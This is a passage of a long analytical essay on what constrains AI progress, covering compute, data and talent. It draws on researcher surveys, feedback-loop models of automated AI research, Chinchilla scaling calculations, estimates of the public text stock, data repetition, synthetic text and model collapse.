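| Data | 51% | About 20% | 47% | 44% |
| Compute | 52% | About 20% | 59% | 40% |

The questions about the two decades covered "more researchers", which is narrower than talent. They also covered better algorithms, which 31 percent of respondents strongly credited for past progress and 53 percent expected to drive future progress.

In line with their answers to the budget question, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects over the previous two years more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, although 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

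The 90 percent figure for talent is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey questions referred to "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" but to "large amounts of compute". Nearly all research requires specialised knowledge, but many good projects need little compute. The budget question is a fairer comparison because respondents had to choose.

Researchers who used a lot of compute worried more than others about getting enough in future and more often changed their plans for lack of it. CSET reports that they also more often made compute their top budget priority. Academics with the highest use worried most. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may choose compute-heavy work and then come to see compute as the limit.

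Even these heavy users worked on a small scale by today's standards. In the analysis of their concerns, the top group starts at just over 50,000 GPU-hours for a respondent's most demanding project, and it combines two usage bands because so few people reached them. The Olmo 3 family of models took 8.34 million chip-hours, about 170 times that threshold, on chips that were probably faster. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, outsiders cannot study the heaviest users separately because research-ethics restrictions prevent CSET from releasing the raw responses.

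The survey also predates ChatGPT and the AI agents that now write much of the leading companies' code. The 52 percent who would have spent extra money on talent include researchers who wanted programmers or engineers, and who today might spend some of that money on running models instead. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what limits frontier companies in 2026, though it remains good evidence about ordinary American AI research in 2022.

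### Do limits on projects add up to limits on the field?

Those who put compute first mainly reply that researchers know what limits their own project, which may not be what limits the field. The survey supports this reply, because respondents asked about AI as a whole credited compute with past progress more often than any other factor, and nearly twice as often as they credited the number of researchers.

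A shortage of compute can also stay hidden because it affects which projects people start. If they don't plan a large training run, they won't have to abandon one for lack of chips. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

Projects also differ enormously in how much they contribute. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress towards more general models, but they think this affects only a small minority of researchers. If that minority produces most of the advances at the frontier, its lack of compute can still determine the pace of progress.

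Musser answered a version of this objection in The Hill. About three quarters of the 25 latest "notable" models with known compute were language models, but far less than that share of AI researchers work on language. Musser concluded that policymakers should serve the whole field rather than plan around "a few important but anomalous language models". This is a reasonable argument about how to spend public research money, but it does not rebut the objection as it applies to frontier progress, which now centres on general-purpose language models.

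Survey answers do not always show that compute matters more than talent. A laboratory that can hire engineers from a competitor may report no shortage of talent even if there are too few engineers overall. Respondents also expected better algorithms to matter more than compute in the following decade, and in 2022 developing those algorithms depended mainly on people.

Publication records provide evidence that doesn't depend on researchers' opinions. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that compute correlated with citations and national funding. It did not find a strong link between compute and whether researchers worked in academia or industry, which fits the similar GPU-hours that both groups reported to CSET. The correlation with citations gives some support to the compute-first view, but well-known groups may get both more compute and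 more citations because of their reputation.

### Interviews about automated research

In interviews about automating AI research, people closer to the frontier named compute as a constraint more often than data. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Possible constraints came up in 16 interviews. Eleven interviewees named compute as a limiting factor and five named data.

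Compute seems to have overtaken the other inputs since the 2022 survey, though the two studies asked different questions. If AI does the research, human researchers are no longer scarce, and whatever else the work needs becomes the constraint. One interviewee at a frontier company expected human time to stop being a major constraint once models could evaluate their own answers. A former frontier researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would have good reason to move chips from customers to research. Ten interviewees mentioned this competition for limited compute as a reason to keep the best models in-house.

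Talent still appears in the answers, in the form of judgement. Fifteen interviewees, more than named compute, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If models remain poor at choosing experiments, researchers with good judgement will stay scarce even when code is easy to produce.

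One of the five who named data, a scientist at a frontier company, said it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". On this view, a company could automate its researchers and still run out of useful data to train its models on.

The figures of 11 and five are a rough guide to what these researchers had in mind. They count mentions, not rankings, so an interviewee who did not bring up data may still think it important. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, and no second person checked how they had sorted the answers into themes.

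Neither study covers regulation in much detail. CSET asked which projects had suffered from too little compute, data or staff, but not which had met legal obstacles. Field and colleagues discussed rules mainly as a way to reduce the risks of automated research. The case for treating regulation as a separate input therefore rests on examples such as delayed permits rather than on researchers' testimony.

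### A disagreement over talent

Some analysts who reject a compute-only account do not count talent as a decisive input either. Marty and Warin argue that control of data and compute now determines who can compete in generative AI, and that advantages in talent or algorithms are temporary. A start-up may hire excellent researchers, but it still lacks Google's years of search queries, Meta's billions of posts and the clusters needed to train on data at that scale. Marty and Warin cite Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), who found that only 33 countries host data centres with AI chips and only 24 can train full-scale models.

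Marty and Warin also discuss the opposing case made by Abbott and Marar (2025), who think that newcomers can get enough data from open collections, data markets and AI models, and that better algorithms reduce how much data they need. Skilled researchers could then make up for a lack of resources. Marty and Warin accept that this can work for specialised products, but reply that a newcomer building a general model first has to catch up with companies that have already trained on most of the world's good text.

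The claim that talent is not enough without data and compute is true, but it does not show which input matters most, since chips are not enough without researchers either. A better argument is that a company can own chips and a private dataset for years, while its researchers can leave next month. Talent is therefore a weak barrier to entry. This matters for who leads and holds power, but much less for the pace of progress, since the field keeps a useful technique when a researcher takes it to a rival.

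Marty and Warin describe advantages in data and compute as inseparable, because a huge dataset is useful only to a company with the chips to process it. They add that the leading companies tend to have plenty of both. If so, a ranking of today's companies cannot show how much each input contributed to their success.

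## The view that the inputs form a feedback system

Other analysts go further than Marty and Warin and argue that each input helps to produce the others. Better models attract customers, whose payments buy chips and whose conversations can become training data. Chips run models that write code and create practice problems for later models. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips and text.

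A company that is short of one input can partly make up for it with the others. It can use compute to generate synthetic data when web text runs out, or look for more efficient algorithms when it can't get chips. On this view, the supply and usefulness of data and talent depend partly on earlier compute, so they are not independent of it. They don't reduce to compute either, because compute also depends on them.

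Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, express this view as a graph. Each point is a quantity, such as data or AI capability, and an arrow from one to another means that the first helps produce the second. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. This is different from the elasticity of substitution in the production function above.

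| Quantity | What it helps to produce | What produces it in the fullest version |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability, further algorithmic improvements | Researchers, AI capability, experimental and inference compute |
| AI capability | Algorithmic improvements, revenue | Algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data |
| Training compute | AI capability | Revenue |
| Experimental and inference compute | Algorithmic improvements | Revenue |
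| Data | AI capability | Revenue |
| Researchers | Algorithmic improvements | Nothing in the model |

### The core loop

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency and the researchers who improve it. Past improvements can make further ones easier, because researchers build on them, or harder, because the easy ideas have already been used. The strength of this effect is the percentage by which the yearly improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1%. A fixed number of researchers could keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate only if the strength were 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

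The next version adds AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute and which helps researchers find improvements. This creates the core loop: better algorithms make more capable models, and those models help to find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates without any growth in researchers or compute if

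s + p × q > 1.

Here s is the direct effect of efficiency on further improvement, q is the effect of efficiency on capability, and p is the effect of capability on improvement. Suppose s is 0.5, q is 2 and p is 0.2. The total effect, s + qp, is 0.9, so algorithms keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. If models become more useful in research and p rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the percentage rate rises.

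Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from full automation. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI improved.

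In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, a figure based on historical estimates. Progress would then be ten times faster after about 17 months. For simplicity, they ignore any shortage of compute or data.

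### Slowdowns and bottlenecks

A total below 1 does not necessarily mean there is a bottleneck. Progress can slow just because ideas become harder to find, while the elasticities stay constant. In that case, another 1 percent of research effort still adds the same percentage to the rate of improvement, so a company can keep up the pace by adding researchers, chips or better models.

In a bottleneck, an elasticity falls as progress continues. Suppose two steps of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that step 1 percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once the step needs only a tenth of its original compute, another 1 percent adds only 0.09 percent, and even if the step needed no compute, the run would still use half the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts",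 in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

A shortage of human judgement or experimental compute can weaken the core loop in the same way. A lack of good data would reduce the effect of better algorithms on capability, however many improvements the models found. As an inexpensive test, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If only doubling both helped much, the inputs would be strong complements.

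An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train faster, gives some evidence of a weakening link. AI agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human work diminished much more slowly. This is one small task, and agents may behave differently on frontier research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached this conclusion.

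### The calibration

To estimate the strength of the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the third term at about 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and gaining one point requires raising efficiency by roughly 15 percent.

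The loop is therefore self-sustaining if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent, which is enough to find the improvement behind the next point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Each point adds an estimated 9 percent to engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, the same 16 points would have made them about nine times as productive.

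At 9 percent, the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. A one-point gain from an outside source, such as a new cluster, would lead to another 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points. AI would make research considerably faster, but research would still need more people or chips to keep accelerating.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent is much less certain than the two figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the model. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which models became more useful. If the first eight points had added 4 percent each, the last eight would have needed to add about 14 percent each to reach the same fourfold gain. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably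 approaching the threshold, but their claim relies on the same calibration, so it is not independent evidence.

Other problems suggest that the estimate is too high. METR (2026) cites its own survey, in which workers reported gains of around twofold, and advises great caution about both surveys. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. Thomas Kwa, however, argues in METR's *Notes* that the true gain is plausibly more than twofold, based on the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce.

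Even an accurate figure for engineers' productivity gains would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs experiments that AI does not make cheaper. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that people would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would require about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly a fortyfold gain.

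The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of this return from Ho and Whitfill's study of three AI subfields. For each estimate, the threshold is 1 divided by the product of 6.5 and the estimated return.

| Return to research | Where it comes from | Research effort one point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Lower end of Ho and Whitfill's widest range | 40% |
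| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 | Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate | 13% |
| 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 8% |
| 3.2 | Upper end of Ho and Whitfill's highest range | 5% |

With a return of 1.9, the 9 percent estimate would already be above the threshold. The comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers. Compute also grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. If so, the return with a fixed stock of chips would be lower.

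Company accounts offer another way to estimate the missing link, the response of effort to capability. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, this response equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a worse one. Older estimates put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3, so the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers for the response to reach 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share at any company. OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but without a starting level, this growth rate does not show how close the share is to half.

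### Loops through revenue

The calibration holds compute and data constant. In the fullest version of the model, capability also raises revenue, which pays for chips and data. More data and training chips raise capability directly, while chips used for experiments and for running AI researchers speed up algorithmic improvement. These loops add to the strength of the core loop, so progress could accelerate even if the core loop alone were too weak to accelerate it.

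Fairly small effects would be enough. If the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the others must supply 0.4. Suppose each point on the index raises a company's revenue by 6.5 percent, and its spending on training chips rises in proportion. The loop through training compute then contributes 0.065 × 6.5, or about 0.4. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of how much a capability gain raises revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that most of the money the companies spend comes from investors rather than customers.

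The model assumes that a company adds chips and data in proportion to its revenue. Anthropic's shortage of chips in 2026 shows that this assumption can fail for a year or more even when a company has plenty of cash. The assumption is even more doubtful for data. One of the main disputes between supporters and critics of the compute-first view is whether money can keep buying useful data at a stable rate. The model can't settle this dispute because it assumes that money can.

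Loops through the wider economy are probably slower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that loops other than the one through algorithms may take five to 20 years to transform society, rather than a few months.

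Even weak feedback loops can matter in combination, though. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that help one another, with economic growth funding more research. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years.

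Feedback also makes the compute-first view hard to test from past trends. If the loops ran steadily for long enough, compute, data and algorithmic efficiency would grow in a stable relation, and data would appear to track compute. Export controls on chips again offer a better test. If data and algorithms kept improving at the old rate despite the controls, the loops through compute would be weak. If researchers responded by finding algorithms that needed fewer chips, the inputs would be partial substitutes, as the feedback view implies.

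Cunningham and colleagues think this response is plausible. Algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs, which could mean that better algorithms are of little use without more compute. But companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI models might look for such algorithms and find them.

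### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop depends only on the skills that help with AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues split capability in two. Narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster, feed back into algorithmic improvement, while broad capabilities determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for the core loop.

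AI research could keep accelerating while models remain short of data about medicine, law or management. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result within hours, which gives it a constant supply of feedback. Chan and colleagues point out that in fields such as biology, models may have to learn from real-world experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive. They also cite a forecast that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

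Mathematically, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capability weakens as efficiency rises. Suppose the core condition adds up to 1.2, so that algorithms and narrow capabilities accelerate. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency also weakens the effect on broad capability by 0.3 percent, the total for broad capability is 0.9, and its growth slows even as AI research speeds up.

The division is a simplification. Mathematics and ordinary software also give quick feedback, so a narrow acceleration would probably reach them. It might also help other fields, since a model used to raise a benchmark score could find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data elsewhere. If the gains did not spread, the feedback loops that run through revenue would weaken, because customers outside software would have little reason to pay more for models that had improved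 mainly at AI research.

### Researchers, time and law

Researchers are the only input that nothing in the graph produces. In the model, revenue buys chips and data but does not train or attract people, although real AI companies hire with the money they raise. The model can represent AI making researchers more productive or less necessary, but it does not account for how many there are. It also describes either one company or a whole economy, so it leaves out rivals who might copy an algorithm or refuse to sell chips. It is therefore better suited to questions about the pace of progress than about leadership or power.

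The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell, one of the nine economists, addresses this in a separate paper, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test each change before making the next. A million AI researchers would face the same limit if they repeated one another's work or had to wait for the same experiment. Trammell still expects automation to speed up research greatly. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly methods of coordinating AI researchers improve, which hardly anyone has measured.

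Timing matters for the other links as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay before an improvement in capability speeds up research, and allows for part of the gain to be lost during development. A feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress can still take years to do so if each cycle includes building a data centre.

The largest omission is regulation, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss but leave out of their equations. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. A modeller could represent those cancellations as slower growth in compute. Other rules would instead change how the inputs affect one another. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways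 to pause particular AI research workloads. Such a pause would cut the link between inference compute and better algorithms without removing any chips.

Regulation may also respond to capability. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the Trump administration, after taking a hands-off approach, introduced new policies in response to Anthropic's Mythos model. If more capable models regularly led to stricter rules, this response would form another feedback loop that slowed the others. Its strength would be hard to express as an elasticity, because a legislature can ignore several generations of models and then pass a strict law after a single accident.

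## Whether compute can make up for limited text data

Cunningham and colleagues' feedback model assumes that a company can keep turning revenue into useful data. This assumption is hard to meet for pretraining text, because people wrote most of it for reasons unrelated to AI and no developer can commission a comparable amount. More chips can still help if the extra computation gets more out of existing text. Data from experts and users, which matters more in post-training, raises separate questions of supply and price.

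### What the scaling law implies

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the group trained according to its findings:

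L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset are, because the preceding text rarely determines what a writer will write next. A/N^a is the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language. B/D^b is the loss added by training on too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer can use compute for a larger model, more tokens or both.

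If compute is unlimited but text is not, the second term shrinks to zero and the third stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With 15 trillion tokens, the third term is 410.7/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.28, or about 0.084. An infinitely large model that read this text once would therefore have a loss of 1.774. With 300 trillion tokens, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the usable public text in the world, its loss would be 1.726.

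Data is a separate limit in that, under the scaling law, no amount of compute spent on model size brings the loss on 15 trillion tokens below 1.774. The difference between 1.774 and 1.726 is small but real. A loss of 1.774 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 5.9 equally likely tokens, and 1.726 to choosing among 5.6.

| Training text | Loss of an unlimited model, published constants | Same constants, unrounded | Epoch AI's re-fit |
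|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 1.774 | 1.766 | 1.849 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 1.726 | 1.724 | 1.828 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which re-fitted them to 240 of the original data points, reconstructed from a published chart. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely and that their fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants match the data better and imply a smaller benefit from extra text.

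The choice of constants affects whether model size or data is the tighter limit. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, making the model infinitely large would lower its loss by about 0.03 under either set of constants. Training it on 20 times as much text would lower the loss by 0.048 under the published constants but by only 0.021 under the re-fit. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens.

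The law may also understate how much a shortage of text hurts large models. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it implies that having less text hurts models of every size equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on repeated passes over 100 to 400 million tokens and found that having less text hurt larger models more.

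### How much public text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They first estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, based on the size of Google's index (about 250 billion pages) and the average amount of text on a page in Common Crawl. A separate estimate based on the number of internet users gave 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach.

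Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of quality, and that training on the same text several times was worth having three to five times as much text. The first adjustment alone leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens. The 300 trillion figure already includes the gain from spending compute on repetition, so multiplying it by a further allowance for repeats counts that gain twice.

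Epoch AI's forecasts of when developers will have used all this text have moved in both directions. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The 2024 paper moved the median to 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032, mainly because new experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could outperform books and scientific papers as training data. The date also depends on how developers build models. Many train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they used five times the recommended amount, the stock would last until 2027. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) suggested that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but that data as a whole probably would not run out by 2030, because developers could turn to synthetic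 data, images and video. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the total stock, including images, video and audio, at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

Some researchers write as if good public text had already run out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) states that frontier training has exhausted high-quality public text, but cites other work for this. Public disclosures don't show whether it is true. Datasets had reached about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, which would take them to nearly 60 trillion in 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 gives only a lower bound of 10 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Arcee, reports 17 trillion, a large share of it probably synthetic. Developers may run short of good text on a particular subject well before they run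 short of text in general, and copyright may prevent them from using some of the text that exists.

### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to use compute in place of new text is to train on the same text for several epochs, or full passes over the dataset. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They compared runs with the same compute but different amounts of distinct text. Their largest model finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion.

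To describe how the benefit fades, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. By this formula, three repeats add nearly as much as three new datasets of the same size. Fifteen repeats add as much as about 9.5 new datasets, and infinitely many would add as much as 15. Repetition can therefore make a dataset worth at most 16 times its size in distinct text.

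The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their own runs. A model with too many parameters for its text starts to memorise passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore kept the Chinchilla law and added a penalty for this overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a constant, R is the number of repeats, and N/U is the size of the model relative to the text.

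Lovelace and colleagues tested the more detailed version of their law against two others by training the models that each recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The Chinchilla law recommended 700 million parameters and ten epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues' law recommended 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues' law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The largest model predicted new text best. When text is scarce, extra compute may therefore help more if it is used to train a larger model than if it is used to repeat the text more times.

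The number of times a model can train on the same text before its loss starts to rise varies widely. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained eight models on the same billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs (passes through the data), and one with 2 billion after fewer than four. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs for web text stayed at about four. The advice to repeat data up to four times is therefore a fair guide for a developer whose text grows with its models, but the limit is too high for one whose models keep growing after its text has stopped.

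The value of repeated text also depends on its subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text, while Wikipedia articles lost much of their value after two uses. The order of repetition also matters, and developers can change it without more compute or text. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text many times in a row did far more damage than cycling through the whole dataset. Two developers with the same chips and text can therefore get quite different results, depending on what their researchers know.

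### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation discourages a model from memorising its training data. The usual method, weight decay, pulls the parameters towards zero at every step, so that the model keeps only patterns that recur in the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much regularisation could help a model learn from a small dataset if compute were unlimited. They point out that web text grows by 3 percent a year, far more slowly than pretraining compute.

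The researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the standard recipe of training for more epochs and adding parameters. This soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay for each model size, and the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with the standard recipe's best result of 3.75.

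Kim and colleagues next trained several models on the same text, starting from different random values, and averaged their predictions. Each model in such an ensemble learns somewhat different features of the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the limit for a single model of any size. They estimated a loss of 3.17 for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

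| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best model | 3.75 | 1 × |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | – | 2.09 × |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model (estimate) | 3.43 | 2.29 × |
| Ensemble of five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | – | 3.75 × |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models (estimate) | 3.17 | 5.17 × |

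Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a developer can train one small model on text that the ensemble generates. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83 percent of the gain from an ensemble of eight. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar data savings. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that the savings would persist with more text, though frontier datasets are about 10,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

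Some of the gains in this field come from correcting poor settings rather than from using more compute. Kim and colleagues also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. Eight copies together scored 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the model trained on the full dataset used other researchers' settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text per training step, had alone raised the score from training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

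Strong weight decay also removed most of the apparent advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that these models gained more from repeated text than ordinary models did. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage in models with 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one, but with strong weight decay the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Adding a second training pass on masked text to a well-regularised ordinary model still improved it about as much as having 1.3 times as much text would, but required extra compute at every step.

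### Rewritten and generated text

A developer can have a model rewrite a document instead of repeating it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), one model turns each web page into several encyclopedia-style articles, and another trains on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The rewrites state the same facts in different words, which makes memorising the wording less useful.

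Companies already generate synthetic training text on a very large scale. For Arcee's Trinity models, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text. A developer with enough chips can therefore produce synthetic text in the quantities used to train frontier models. Measuring how much human text those tokens replaced requires a comparison with the same model trained without them.

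Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared repeating human text with paraphrasing it to train models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write up to 16 paraphrases of each document, as questions, tables and other formats. They then calculated how many new human tokens each repeated or paraphrased token was worth. With 20 tokens of human text per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. Based on their fitted formula, they expect paraphrasing to become ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

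That forecast assumes the same small paraphraser throughout, and a frontier company could use a much better one. But the experiment also makes paraphrasing look more effective than it is. Qin and colleagues didn't count the compute used to write the paraphrases. The paraphraser had also learned from its own training data, so its output could contain knowledge that was missing from the documents it rewrote. When a strong model writes text for a weaker one, some of the gain that seems to come from compute actually comes from the strong model's training data.

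More selective methods try to find what a model has not yet learned. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes generators rewarded for text that is faithful to its human source and useful to the model being trained. This reward could delay the point at which the model learns nothing from another rewrite, but the facts must still come from the source.

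### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse, an effect known as model collapse. Kim and colleagues cite several papers on it, including one by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). If each new model is trained only on text generated by the one before, rare phrases can disappear. A phrase that appears once in a million documents may be missing from the sample that the first model generates, so the second model never sees it. Errors can also spread, because each model is trained to reproduce its predecessor's mistakes along with everything else.

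A simple calculation shows why it matters whether generated data replaces human data or adds to it. Here the "model" is an estimate of an average from n human measurements, each with a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1/n. The model generates n new measurements scattered around its estimate, and the next model learns from those alone. Each generation adds another 1/n, so the error reaches 10/n after ten generations and keeps growing.

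If each model learns from the human measurements and all the data generated since, the tenth batch is a tenth of the data. It therefore moves the estimate a tenth as far as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much squared error. After ten generations the total squared error is 1.55/n, and it never exceeds 1.65/n.

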